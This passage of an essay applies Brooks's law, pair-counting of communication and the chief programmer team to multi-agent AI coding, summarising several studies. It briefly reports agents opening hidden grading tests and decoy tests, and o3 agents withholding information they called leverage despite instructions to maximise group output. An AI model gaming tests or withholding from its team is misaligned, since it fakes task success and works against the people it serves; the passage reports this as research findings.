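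In 1975 Brooks recommended either cutting the task down or setting a new schedule with enough time to avoid a second delay. Data that Barry Boehm collected from 63 projects, mostly in aerospace, support setting a new schedule. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in man-months. Hardly any project succeeded in less than three quarters of that time, however many people worked on it. For a task of 12 man-months, the formula gives 5.7 months, and three quarters of this is 4.3. If this limit holds for so small a task, the four-month plan in Brooks's example was too short from the start.

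### Why studies of open-source projects disagree

Other researchers have studied the effect of team size using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. These records list every commit, or saved set of changes, with its author and date. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette and colleagues, 2014) found that people produced more per head in larger groups. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) summarises the method. The researchers divided the history of 164 open-source projects into five-day periods and compared the number of active developers with the number of commits. Output grew in proportion to the number of developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. The advantage disappeared above 30 to 50 active developers.

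Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in a 2016 study of 58 large projects. When a team doubled, each active developer made about 15% fewer commits and changed about 22% fewer characters of code. Team size explained only a small part of the variation between projects.

Scholtes also co-wrote a larger study, *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), which measured productivity in eight ways across 201 projects, with teams of two to more than a thousand people. Taking into account how much developers edited each other's code, the researchers found that doubling a team's size lowered the average output per member by 22% to 30%. Developers were also less productive in teams where they more often had to change other people's code.

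Both sides attributed their disagreement to the choice of projects. About 82% of the projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues deliberately chose projects with more. Gote and colleagues point out that a random sample from GitHub consists almost entirely of small teams. They counted 95,763 suitable projects with two to four people and only 28 with more than 871.

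Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each method to the other side's projects. If the choice of projects fully explained the disagreement, the results should have switched. Instead, they depended more on the method than on the projects. With Sornette's method, output still grew faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, it grew more slowly than the team in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample.

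Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues calculated a slope for each 250-day period and averaged only the statistically significant ones, which removed many slopes near zero and raised the average. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when a few people often upload code that already exists. This makes a small team look extremely productive and later, larger teams look worse by comparison. The two methods had differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects in which output grew faster than the team. Correcting both biases and using all the projects reduced that gap to 49 points.

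Part of the remaining gap may come from how the studies defined a team. Sornette and colleagues counted the people who were active in the same five days. Busy periods have more commits and more people making them, so this measure of team size partly measures output. Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, including people who made one small change nine months earlier and never returned. Gut and Goldman did not test how much the length of these periods matters.

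Of the two results, the decline in output per person has held up better so far. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis by Gote and colleagues on ten projects, using four programs to extract the data. The decline appeared with all four, although other results changed with the program. A software error is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, but the repeated analysis does not show what causes it.

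None of these studies tests Brooks's law in the strict sense, though some use its name. If doubling a team lowers output per person by 22% to 30%, the team still produces 40% to 56% more in total. Under Brooks's law, total progress would have to fall, at least for long enough to delay the finish. Open-source projects also often have no deadline, and people join them for their own reasons, including the project's success.

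### The same project with agents

Suppose three agents have a task of 12 agent-hours and a deadline in four hours. After two hours they have finished only the first quarter, so nine agent-hours remain, and the director adds two agents. Each newcomer takes an assumed six minutes to read the instructions, notes and relevant files, and no other agent has to stop work to teach it.

Training now takes 0.2 agent-hours, compared with 3 man-months for the human team. If there are no other losses, the five agents finish after 3.84 hours, about ten minutes before the deadline. The table adds the loss from redividing the work and testing for longer, in man-months for people and agent-hours for agents. Without newcomers, the human team would finish after 5 months and the agents after 5 hours.

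| Other losses | Five people finish after (months) | Five agents finish after (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 4.44 |
| 6 | 5.60 | 5.04 |

These losses can reach 5.8 units for the agents, compared with 3 for the people, before the newcomers delay the project. Fast reading does not reduce the losses, however. An agent that hands over half of an unfinished part has to save its work and write down what it meant to do next, because the other agent cannot see its context. If it leaves something out, the newcomer may repeat work or build something that does not fit.

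Dividing work badly can cancel the benefit of extra agents, as it did for the self-organised teams of Mieczkowski and colleagues and for Carlini's agents on the Linux kernel. Longer testing also remains a problem, because tests take just as long to run however quickly an agent wrote the code.

### The case that copying abolishes training cost

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a strong argument for agents in his 2025 essay "What fully automated firms will look like". A company can hire only so many excellent people, and each has to learn how the company works. Patel argued that a firm of AI workers could copy its best ones with their skills, judgement and unwritten knowledge intact. It could also afford to teach an AI worker far more than a company could teach any human employee, because the cost would be spread over thousands of copies.

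Patel was writing about future AI that can do every job in a company, but directors can already do a limited version of this. An agent's context is text, which software can copy exactly. If one agent has spent an hour getting to know a project, a director can start ten more from a copy of its context, all with the same information. Both t and k in the formula are then close to zero. Human teams can't copy a member's knowledge this way. Brooks cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can sustain staff growth of about 30% a year, and that faster growth strains the informal structure through which people communicate.

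The difference between veterans and newcomers is also much smaller among agents. Brooks's example depends on that difference, because the three people who know the project have to stop working to help the two who don't. Carlini's agents remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so an agent added on the last day would have known about as much as one just starting its hundredth session. It could have read the same notes and started work without taking anyone's time.

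### What a new session has to learn

The drawback is that agents that lose their context at the end of each session must be brought up to speed again every time, which makes them an extreme case of staff turnover. In simulations reported in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) found that replacing staff and bringing newcomers up to speed can raise both the cost and the duration of a project.

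If Carlini's sixteen agents ran day and night for two weeks, their nearly 2,000 sessions averaged about 2.7 hours. Six minutes of reading at the start would take about 4% of each session, and half an hour would take 19%. Brooks cites staff turnover of 20% a year for long projects, which implies an average stay of about five years. A month of training is less than 2% of that. An agent may therefore learn a project thousands of times faster than a person and still spend a larger share of its time learning it. The actual share for Carlini's agents is unknown, because his token counts do not separate this reading from the rest of the work.

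This recurring overhead slows every agent, old or new. It is a reason to give agents longer sessions or better notes, but it hardly affects whether adding an agent to a late project will help.

Copying an agent's context into a new agent avoids some of the repeated reading, but the copied material leaves less room for the new agent's own task. The new agent also inherits any misunderstanding in the original. On a long project, the copy includes only a small part of what earlier sessions found out, because a context contains only what one agent has recently read and written.

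Written records may not teach a new worker everything it needs to know. Brooks saw companies move a software project from one laboratory to another about half a dozen times, and none of the moves succeeded. The new teams in effect started over, despite good documentation, well-advanced designs and some colleagues from the old team. Brooks blamed the loss of the bonds between the old team's members, and agents have no such bonds. Another plausible explanation is that the old team knew things it had never written down, such as why it had rejected an obvious solution. A new agent would lack that knowledge too, and might try the rejected solution again. This may matter even more in research, where published results often omit failed attempts, but that is an extrapolation from software.

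Sometimes only the human director knows what a new agent needs to know. Each new agent may then need an explanation, so the director becomes the experienced worker who has to stop and teach, and k in the formula is no longer zero.

The amount to learn also grows with the project. McKinney began to see agents struggle with codebases approaching 100,000 lines, much of which earlier agents had written. Colleagues at the software company Posit had even more trouble with agents in codebases of over a million lines. McKinney describes code that is larger and more complicated than necessary, and each unnecessary feature gives later sessions more to read. These are one developer's observations, and McKinney expects that better models may soon make them seem outdated. If they hold, a new agent has the most to learn late in a project, when the director is most likely to want to add one.

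A director can reduce the reading by designing the software well. On OS/360, every programmer received the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended instead dividing a program into modules and showing programmers how to use the modules they did not write, but not the code inside. Brooks called this a "recipe for disaster" in 1975 and conceded in 1995 that Parnas had been right. A newcomer to such a program, human or agent, needs to learn one module and its connections. But Brooks warned that hiding the details can lead to faults when the parts are combined, so some of the time saved on training may go into longer system tests.

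### Does the law hold for agents?

The experiments on agent teams by Mieczkowski and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues do not test whether adding agents to a late project makes it later, because the researchers fixed the size of each team before work began. Carlini's difficulties with the Linux kernel arose partway through his compiler project, but they do not show that the extra agents delayed it.

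Brooks's law should hold less often for agents than for people, judging by its causes. If hours of divisible work remain and the director can hand out new parts without disturbing the old ones, the few minutes a new agent spends reading will not make the project later. Adding agents can still cause a delay when the work is nearly done, when they disrupt work in progress, or when each of them needs a long explanation from the director.

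Brooks's law would be much easier to test directly with agents than with people. Researchers could stop a late project at a chosen point and copy its files and the agents' contexts. They could then have the original team finish one copy and a larger team finish the other, and repeat the comparison enough times to rule out chance.

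## How communication grows with the number of agents

Besides training, Brooks counted intercommunication as a burden on growing teams, meaning the exchanges workers need to fit their parts together. Training grows in proportion to the number of workers, because each newcomer needs it once, but intercommunication can grow much faster, because it depends on how many pairs of workers have to agree.

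### Counting the pairs

In a team of n workers, each worker can pair up with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two gives n(n − 1), but this counts every pair twice, once from each side. The number of pairs is therefore:

n(n − 1)/2

| Workers | Pairs | Links if everyone talks only to one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |

Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Brooks thought matters get worse still when three or more workers have to settle something together. He noted that n workers can form almost 2ⁿ different groups. Eight workers can form 247 groups of two or more.

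The formula measures intercommunication only if workers must coordinate each part separately with every other part. If each part connects to just two others, most of the 28 pairs in a team of eight don't need to communicate.

Brooks saw organisation as a way to reduce the number of pairs that need to talk. The extreme case is a star, in which everyone talks only to one coordinator. A star of n workers, including the coordinator, needs n − 1 links, so sixteen workers need 15 links instead of 120. But the coordinator takes part in every exchange. A question from one worker to another takes two messages, and the coordinator has to understand both workers' tasks well enough to pass it on correctly. Brooks also warned that real communication forms a network even though lines of authority form a tree, and he thought this mismatch was why companies keep adding committees and task forces.

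Agents arranged in a star, with one agent at the centre, send fewer messages than the number of pairs would suggest. *COOP²* (2026) compared teams of three and six agents in a simulated environment with shared resources. With a central agent, teams of six sent nearly twice as many messages as teams of three in most settings, although the number of pairs rises fivefold, from 3 to 15. Even so, the messages interrupted agents at work. Compared with working independently, communicating through a central agent raised the score of six agents on the small model GPT-5.4-mini by about 60%, but lowered the score of three agents on the stronger GPT-5.4 by 67%. The stronger agents' plans were good enough that synchronising them mostly caused delay.

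### Recording who talks to whom

A finished program rarely shows how much the agents that wrote it had to communicate. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) measures this communication directly in 1,902 recorded runs with teams of one to sixteen agents. It represents each run as a network of agents and files, in which every message, file write and file read is a link with a time and a size. A run succeeded only if the finished program passed every test.

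Most runs used one of two small programming tasks. In the distributed task, the researchers split the specification of a single function into four parts: the format of the result, the rules for a valid order, the discounts and the sorting. No agent received the whole specification or knew who held the rest. In the chained task, a program processed data in four steps, and each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps. An agent knew its own steps in full but little about the others, so neighbours had to agree on what data would pass between their steps.

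The researchers also varied whether one agent had the title of coordinator, and whether the team could, could not or had to coordinate through shared files. They ran most combinations ten times, so a single success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the tasks were artificial, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models or real projects.

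In the main runs, the agents could reach the hidden tests, and they opened them in 234 runs. Destefanis and Aste therefore repeated the most important eight-agent conditions 244 times with decoys in place of the grading files. The findings on coordinators and shared files held up, even though agents opened the decoy tests in 80% of these runs.

### From 6 messages to 71

On the distributed task, teams sent an average of 6.1 messages per run with two agents, 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. All 30 of these runs succeeded, so the extra messages did not raise the success rate.

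Destefanis and Aste describe such growth with an exponent k, where the number of messages is proportional to nᵏ. Doubling the team doubles the messages if k is 1 and quadruples them if k is 2. On the chained task, growth was nearly quadratic, with k at 1.92 in one session and 1.93 in a second session with identical prompts. On the distributed task, k was much less stable, at 1.76 in one session and 2.44 in the other. In one configuration, runs averaged 31.4 messages in one session and 2.0 in the other. A director who tries a team once therefore learns little about how much it will usually communicate, at least when the task leaves the agents free to organise themselves.

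The pair formula is not exactly quadratic for small teams. From two workers to eight, the number of pairs rises from 1 to 28, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4. The number of messages would grow at this rate if each pair exchanged the same number regardless of team size. In the distributed task, messages grew at this rate in one session and more slowly in the other. In the chained task, they grew more slowly in both.

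The slower growth means each pair talked less as the team grew. In the session with 71.3 messages, an agent sent each teammate about 3 messages on average in a team of two and 1.27 in a team of eight. Destefanis and Aste conclude that much of the growth comes from an early round of introductions. Each of eight agents can contact seven others for the first time, so up to 56 of the 71 messages could be first contacts, compared with 2 of the 6 in a team of two.

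The timing partly supports this. On the distributed task, 90% of the pairs that ever talked had done so within the first fifth of the messaging period in one session, but teams of eight in the other session took until about 60% of the way through to reach that share. The network data don't include what the messages said, so an "introduction" may already contain a question or an answer that the work requires.

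After first contact, more pairs of agents stayed in touch on the distributed task than on the chained task. Destefanis and Aste counted a pair as staying in touch if at least one agent sent the other two or more messages. With four agents, their averages work out at 5.8 of the 6 possible pairs on the distributed task and 3.1 on the chained task. A chain of four steps has three places where one agent's work meets another's, so the chained teams kept up about as many connections as the work required, though not always between neighbours. With eight agents, about 22 of 28 pairs stayed in touch on the distributed task and 12 on the chained task.

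As Brooks's condition predicts, nearly all the agents keep communicating with each other when all the parts have to fit together, but many of the possible pairs do not communicate when each part has to fit only its neighbours. "Introductions" therefore describes the growth better on the chained task than on the distributed one.

Both main tasks had only four parts, so four members of each eight-agent team had no part of their own. On the distributed task, these four sent 62% of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Adding more agents than there were parts therefore interrupted the working agents more often without helping them.

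### Why the messages levelled off

Destefanis and Aste wanted to separate the effect of team size from the effect of idle agents, so they built a chain of sixteen steps, which gives every member of a sixteen-agent team something to do. They ran it 20 times at each size. The average number of messages rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then stayed about the same at 46.8 with sixteen.

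Teams of sixteen agents sent fewer messages to single teammates than teams of eight did (12.2 per run, down from 34.6) and more broadcasts to the whole team (34.0, up from 12.3). In 12 of the 20 runs with sixteen agents, the team used only broadcasts.

But a broadcast is one message for the sender and n − 1 messages for the recipients. Counting messages received changes the picture:

- Eight agents received about 34.6 + 12.3 × 7 = 121 messages.
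- Sixteen agents received about 12.2 + 34.0 × 15 = 522 messages.

The total number of messages received therefore rose 4.3 times, as did the number of pairs of agents, from 28 to 120. Each agent had about 33 messages to read instead of 15, so the plateau applies only to sending. These figures assume that agents opened everything they were sent, and messages did get shorter as teams grew. A language model can easily read 33 messages, but they take up room in its context.

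Agents also use broadcasts when training leaves them free to choose. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one number and asked the team for a sorted list of all the numbers. They assigned no roles and rewarded the whole team for a correct list. After training in teams of four, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent, and 93% of attempts succeeded. When the researchers instead rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, many agents stopped sharing their numbers, and success fell to 13%.

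Without further training, the teams kept an advantage over the alternatives up to twelve agents, but struggled at sixteen. One reason is that the chance of at least one failed transfer grows with the size of the team. Suppose each transfer of a number, including sending, reading and recording it, works with probability q. An agent in a team of n then has all the numbers with probability qⁿ⁻¹. If q is 95%, this is 86% in a team of four and only 46% in a team of sixteen. A larger team therefore needs more transfers, and each one has to be more reliable.

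If every agent broadcasts once, sixteen agents receive 240 messages in total. In a star, where the other agents each send one message to a central agent, only 15 are needed, because only one agent has to have the complete list. Jha and colleagues let teams organise this way, but most did not. Their model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so stronger agents may organise themselves better. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports that the models it tested were largely unable to coordinate 50 to 100 agents.

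### When shared files are cheaper than messages

An agent writes a shared file once for everyone, just as it sends a broadcast once. Other agents can also read the file when they need it, even if they join later.

In the distributed task, the team had to bring together the four parts of the specification. Requiring teams of eight to coordinate through files cut their output tokens by about 42%, compared with letting them choose how to coordinate. When agents could choose, they mostly messaged one teammate at a time, so they had to repeat anything meant for everyone. In the sealed runs where two agents held conflicting rules, the requirement reduced messages from 134 to 26 per run. Teams succeeded about as often either way, completing 48 of 60 runs when files were mandatory and 49 of 62 when files were optional.

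Message text accounted for only a small part of the saving. In the main runs, it shrank by about 9,000 tokens per run, worth cents, while the cost of total output fell by about $1.80 at list prices. Agents presumably also did less work deciding what to write to whom and dealing with the replies. The earlier context they reread at each turn fell as well, from a total of about 10.5 million to 6.6 million tokens per run.

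On the chained task, the same requirement raised output tokens by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. These agents already passed their work along in files, despite instructions to coordinate through messages, so the requirement only made them write and read more files. With sixteen agents, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without it. A director can therefore watch a few runs first and require shared files if the agents keep sending the same information to different teammates.

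Agents that share information through files still have to read them. On the distributed task, when files were mandatory, the number of file reads grew as roughly the number of agents to the power of 1.7. Brooks had a similar problem with the OS/360 workbook. Changes averaged 150 pages a day, and inserting the new pages took up a significant part of each programmer's day until the project switched to microfiche. Agents have no pages to insert and can search for the passage they need, so a shared record should suit them better than it suited Brooks's programmers.

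### A coordinator in name only

Naming one agent the coordinator in the prompt did not turn the team into a star network, where everyone reports to one agent. Destefanis and Aste looked for channels that carried significantly more than an even share of an agent's messages, as channels to a central agent would. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the distributed task and 2 among 1,077 on the chained task.

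A coordinator was expected to help most when two agents received contradictory rules, such as whether an order for zero items is valid, and the team had to choose one. In the sealed runs, teams without a coordinator succeeded 69 times out of 91, and teams with one succeeded 69 times out of 93. Success is an imperfect measure of a coordinator's help because the hidden tests accepted only one of the rules, so a coordinator could settle the dispute promptly and still choose the wrong one.

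The coordinator title may have failed because only the coordinator's own prompt mentioned it. The other agents had no instructions to report to the coordinator or follow its decisions, and the software let any agent message any other.

A hub does form when the software gives the team a lead agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent created the workers, assigned their tasks and received their results. When the agents could also message each other during the work, in teams running on the strongest model, 84% of messages went to the lead and only 4% went from one worker to another.

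The extra messages did not improve the programs. Scores stayed about the same for the two stronger models and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points for the weakest. Samway and colleagues explain that most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive each worker's results anyway. An extra channel helps only if it carries something the recipient needs and would not otherwise get in time.

### The rounding rule that nobody settled

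The clearest failure in Destefanis and Aste's study involved a chain of eight steps for calculating invoices. Teams of two and teams of four agents each succeeded in nine of ten runs. Teams of eight failed all ten, each time because of a disagreement about rounding.

The instructions for the seventh step, which calculates tax, were to pass the tax on unrounded. The instructions for the eighth step, which formats the invoices, were to round every figure once, at the end. Together, they mean that only the eighth step should round. The order matters because three taxes of $1.004 add up to $3.01 if a program rounds the total, but to $3.00 if it rounds each tax first. The tests required exact results, so a one-cent difference was enough to fail a run.

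Team size changed who held the instructions. When two agents owned four steps each, or four agents owned two each, one agent owned steps seven and eight and could read both instructions. Eight agents owned one step each, so the rounding rule was split between two agents who each followed half of it, with neither responsible for the whole rule.

The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs and sent more messages than the teams of four, but they never reached an agreement. The number of pairs does not predict this kind of failure well. A chain of eight owners has only seven boundaries, and one unsettled boundary was enough to spoil the result. A director can prevent this by giving the steps on both sides of a boundary to one agent, stating the rounding rule to everyone, or making one agent responsible for testing the two steps together.

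The failure resembles those in CooperBench, a test of pairs of coding agents. *AECP* (2026) summarises the three causes that CooperBench identified: agents ignored what a partner had told them about its plans, did not make changes they had promised, or never established the shared information that a joint decision required. In all three cases, agents can exchange many messages and still write code that does not fit together.

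Better models may not eliminate such failures. kirancodes.me's *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues that a request in ordinary language always leaves some choices open, so agents working in parallel have to settle on the same interpretation. Computer scientists call this a consensus problem. A 1985 theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson shows that, however intelligent the participants are, no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash.

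The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but it does not imply that failure is common. Real computer networks routinely reach agreement, for example by setting time limits on replies. The invoice agents did not need to invent a rule, because their instructions already contained one, and a more capable pair might well have noticed this by comparing instructions. The theorem is therefore a reason for directors to test the combined result, but it does not explain why these teams failed ten times out of ten.

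### Twenty agents instead of ten

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested larger teams on a simpler problem. The agents held 100 pieces of information between them, and each task required four. A public directory showed who held each piece. Agents could request and send information without penalty, and they had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Every agent in a team used the same model, and each team ran for 20 rounds. The models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

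The table shows the results of doubling the team. The fixed policy is a simple program that asks every holder for each missing piece, answers every request and submits finished tasks at once.

| Model | Tasks, 10 agents | Tasks, 20 agents | Messages per task, 10 agents | Messages per task, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
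| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 29.0 | 35.2 |
| Fixed policy | 204.0 | 400.2 | 7.7 | 11.5 |

With most models, doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20 increased the number of completed tasks, but by less than double, and each task took more messages. In the three most productive teams, the total number of messages grew by a factor of about 2.5, while the number of pairs of agents grew by a factor of 4.2, from 45 to 190. Messages could grow more slowly than pairs because the directory told agents whom to ask, so they did not have to talk to everyone.

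Yadav and colleagues report a much sharper decline in "pipeline efficiency", the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, but their figures for twenty agents appear to measure something else. The reported figure fell from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with twenty for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Each model's twenty-agent figure equals its number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that twenty agents could complete. Dividing the ten-agent task counts by 200 in the same way gives a much smaller decline, from 80.5% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. On this measure, o3 improved slightly, from 17.2% to 18.4%.

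The choice of model mattered more than team size. Ten agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than twice as many tasks as twenty on o3. To find out why o3 did so badly, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. The o3 team reached 95% of the fixed policy's output when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made the requests and the agents had to answer them. The agents could do the work but often withheld information, although they lost nothing by sharing it.

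The agents' written reasoning often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip. A small bonus for each piece of information shared nearly tripled the o3 team's output. Adding lines of communication does little for a team whose members do not answer each other, so a director should check whether two or three agents do so before starting twenty.

### Do people and agents face the same growth?

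Nielsen's *The Mythical Agent-Month* quotes Jason Gorman, a software development expert and founder of the company Codemanship (SE Radio, *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development*, 2026), responding to a report that a team of six using AI could deliver more than a team of 26. Gorman would have expected this even without AI. The number of lines of communication rises steeply as a team grows, whether its members are people or AI, and Gorman says that agents need coordinating just as people do.

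Gorman is right about the number of possible lines of communication, because the formula does not depend on who the workers are. In the distributed task, agents used nearly all of these lines when the work required it. They might do the same in research where every finding affects every other part of the project, though this extrapolates from a small programming task.

But agents do not always use all the lines of communication, and they may spend less time on each one. On the chained task many pairs had little or no contact, and the teams of sixteen replaced most individual messages with broadcasts. People can also work in chains and send group emails, but they read more slowly. If a person takes two minutes to read and deal with a message, 33 messages take more than an hour, while an agent can read them in seconds. None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, so we can't tell from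 them how large the difference is.

The savings apply to sending and reading messages, but reaching agreement is a separate problem. Brooks describes a programmer who makes a rarely used function slower while a colleague designs another part of the system to depend on its speed. He thought the programmer should announce such a change to everyone, which is far easier with agents than with a thousand people. But the invoice teams discussed rounding in every run and still failed, so a director also has to make sure someone is responsible for the decision.

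## The chief programmer team, with people and with agents

A team can reduce disagreement by leaving the design to one member, as in Harlan Mills's chief programmer team. Brooks adopted the idea because a large system needs many people to finish it on time, but its design has to come from only a few to be coherent.

### Few minds and many hands

Small teams appealed to Brooks partly because programmers differ so much. Sackman, Erikson and Grant had measured a group of experienced programmers. The best were about ten times as productive as the worst, and their programs were about five times better in speed and use of memory. Experience did not predict performance, although Brooks doubted that this was true everywhere.

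These differences suggest a drastic remedy. If a project has 200 people, and its 25 managers are its most competent programmers, the company could dismiss the other 175 and put the managers back to programming. Brooks objected that 25 people are too many for a small team, which by common consent has at most ten members, so about five would have to go back to managing. He also thought 25 were too few to build a system the size of OS/360, which would have taken even the original 200 decades.

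Mills's proposal keeps many people on a project but lets only a few of them design. Brooks compared this arrangement to a surgical team, in which one person cuts and the rest help, and contrasted it with a "hog-butchering team", in which every member cuts away at the problem.

### Ten people around one surgeon

Brooks expanded Mills's idea into a team of ten. The surgeon, whom Mills called the chief programmer, decides what the program should do, designs it, writes it, tests it and drafts its documentation. Brooks wanted the surgeon to have great talent and ten years of experience. The copilot is less experienced but could do any part of the surgeon's job. The copilot discusses the design with the surgeon, represents the team in talks with other teams, knows all the code intimately and can take over in an emergency. The copilot may write code but is not responsible for any of it, and the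 surgeon may ignore the copilot's advice.

The other eight people save the surgeon's time:

- The administrator handles money, staff, office space and machines, though the surgeon has the last word.
- The editor reworks the surgeon's draft documentation, adds references and sees it through production.
- Two secretaries assist the administrator and the editor.
- The program clerk keeps every version of the programs and the results of every run in a library that the whole team can see.
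- The toolsmith builds and maintains whatever tools this particular surgeon wants.
- The tester devises test cases from the specification, and also supplies data for everyday debugging.
- The language lawyer knows the programming language in detail and finds neat ways to do difficult things in it. One language lawyer can serve two or three surgeons.

Nearly all the work passes through the surgeon, who tries out ideas on the copilot and writes the code. The clerk enters the code into the computer and files the results, and the surgeon uses the tester's cases to find what to fix. Mills considered the shared library vital because it turned programs from private property into team property.

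In an ordinary team of two, each programmer designs and writes part of the program. They have to bargain over shared resources, such as memory, and settle differences by discussion or compromise. The surgeon and the copilot both know the whole program, and the surgeon settles any difference alone. A surgeon would have handled both halves of the rounding rule that the invoice agents failed to settle.

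### Two hundred people and twenty minds

Seven of the ten team members are professionals who might otherwise each have designed part of the program, so Brooks reckoned that this arrangement divides the number of minds behind the design by seven. A project with 200 people has 20 such teams, so it has to coordinate only 20 surgeons instead of about 140 professionals. That reduces the possible pairs from 9,730 to 190.

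A system built by twenty surgeons can still have parts that do not fit together. Brooks therefore wanted one system architect to design the whole system from the top down, so that it would have conceptual integrity. He considered this the most important quality of a system, and would leave out a good feature if it did not fit the rest. His example was the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to keep to the original plan. Many other European cathedrals combine clashing styles because each generation tried to improve on the last.

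Brooks argued for conceptual integrity because it makes a system easier to use. An operating system is supposed to make a computer easier to use, but its manuals are ten to twenty times as long as the description of the computer itself. The system helps only if it saves users more time than they spend learning it. Brooks therefore judged a design by how much it can do relative to how many concepts a user has to learn. The builders of OS/360 thought it the finest operating system because it did the most, and the builders of a rival system for the PDP-10 computer thought the same of theirs because it was simple. Brooks thought each group had achieved half of the goal.

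Brooks separated architecture from implementation so that a few people could control the concepts of a very large system. He used "architecture" to mean the complete description of what the user sees, and "implementation" to mean how the system produces it. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob. A child who has learned it can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower, even though their mechanisms differ. IBM's System/360 computers had one architecture and about nine implementations. The ideas in their manual came from about ten people, but only two wrote it, because writing a precise description requires many small decisions that have to be consistent.

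### Ten architects or 150 implementers

Brooks learned the value of this separation when he abandoned it on OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people and said they could write the system's specifications properly in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The control program manager had 150 people. He promised that they could write good, practical specifications on time if the architects coordinated the work, and pointed out that his people would otherwise sit idle for ten months.

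The manager of architecture replied that the 150 people would also finish three months late, and with a much worse result. Brooks gave them the work anyway, and both predictions came true. The resulting lack of conceptual integrity made the system far more expensive to build and change, and Brooks estimated that it added a year to debugging. That estimate is his own judgement, since nobody can know how the architects' version would have turned out.

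Brooks later concluded that the 150 could have been working. Once implementers know roughly what a system should do, how fast it must run and how much memory it may use, they can start designing its internal parts, choosing algorithms and building tools while the architects finish the specification.

A director of agents has less reason to repeat this mistake. An employer pays programmers even when they are idle, but an agent costs nothing until someone starts it, so the director can finish the specification first. An impatient director may still be tempted to start sixteen agents on a vague idea, and the agents would then make the design decisions, as the 150 implementers did.

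### The New York Times project

Between 1969 and 1971, IBM tried a chief programmer team on a large contract to build a system for searching the *New York Times*'s archive of clippings. Users at 64 terminals in the newspaper's offices could search an index, read abstracts and view photographed articles through remotely controlled television cameras. F. T. Baker of IBM's Federal Systems Division described the project in a 1972 paper, which IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973) reprinted.

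Baker's team had a smaller permanent core than Brooks's, with a chief programmer, a backup programmer and a librarian, who did the work of the program clerk. A project manager handled the contract, a systems analyst wrote specifications and several programs, and five other programmers joined for particular parts. The team produced 83,324 lines of source code in 132 man-months, but the rate per person depends on which work one counts.

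| Work counted | Man-months | Lines per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the program units | 64.5 | 65 |
| The same, with system design and documentation | 89 | 47 |
| The same, with the librarian | 96.5 | 43 |
| The whole team, without the analysis of requirements | 120 | 35 |

Baker wrote that chief programmer teams should probably be able to double normal productivity. He reported that the programs that maintained the system's files passed their acceptance test with no errors, and that none had appeared in later use by the time he wrote. Five weeks of testing on the rest of the system found only small errors. The specification changed six times, and the small team adapted each time.

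"One mind" describes the design of this system better than its code. The chief and the backup did 26 of the 64.5 man-months of designing, writing and testing units, and other people did the remaining 60%. The chief and the backup wrote the core and set the framework, and the others added functions to it.

Baker did not know whether the method would work on larger projects, and his team had been unusually experienced. He also thought chief programmers might be harder to find than he had expected. They answer to the customer and to their own managers for everything technical, so they need to be good managers as well as creative programmers. Brooks called the results phenomenally good but noted that they came from a single small-scale test.

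### How much the team itself contributed

The *Times* project does not isolate the chief programmer's effect, because IBM introduced three other methods at the same time: the shared library, structured programming and top-down development. Structured programming builds programs from a few standard patterns so that a reader can follow them from top to bottom. In top-down development, programmers write the controlling parts first and add the details later, so they can test each new part in a working system.

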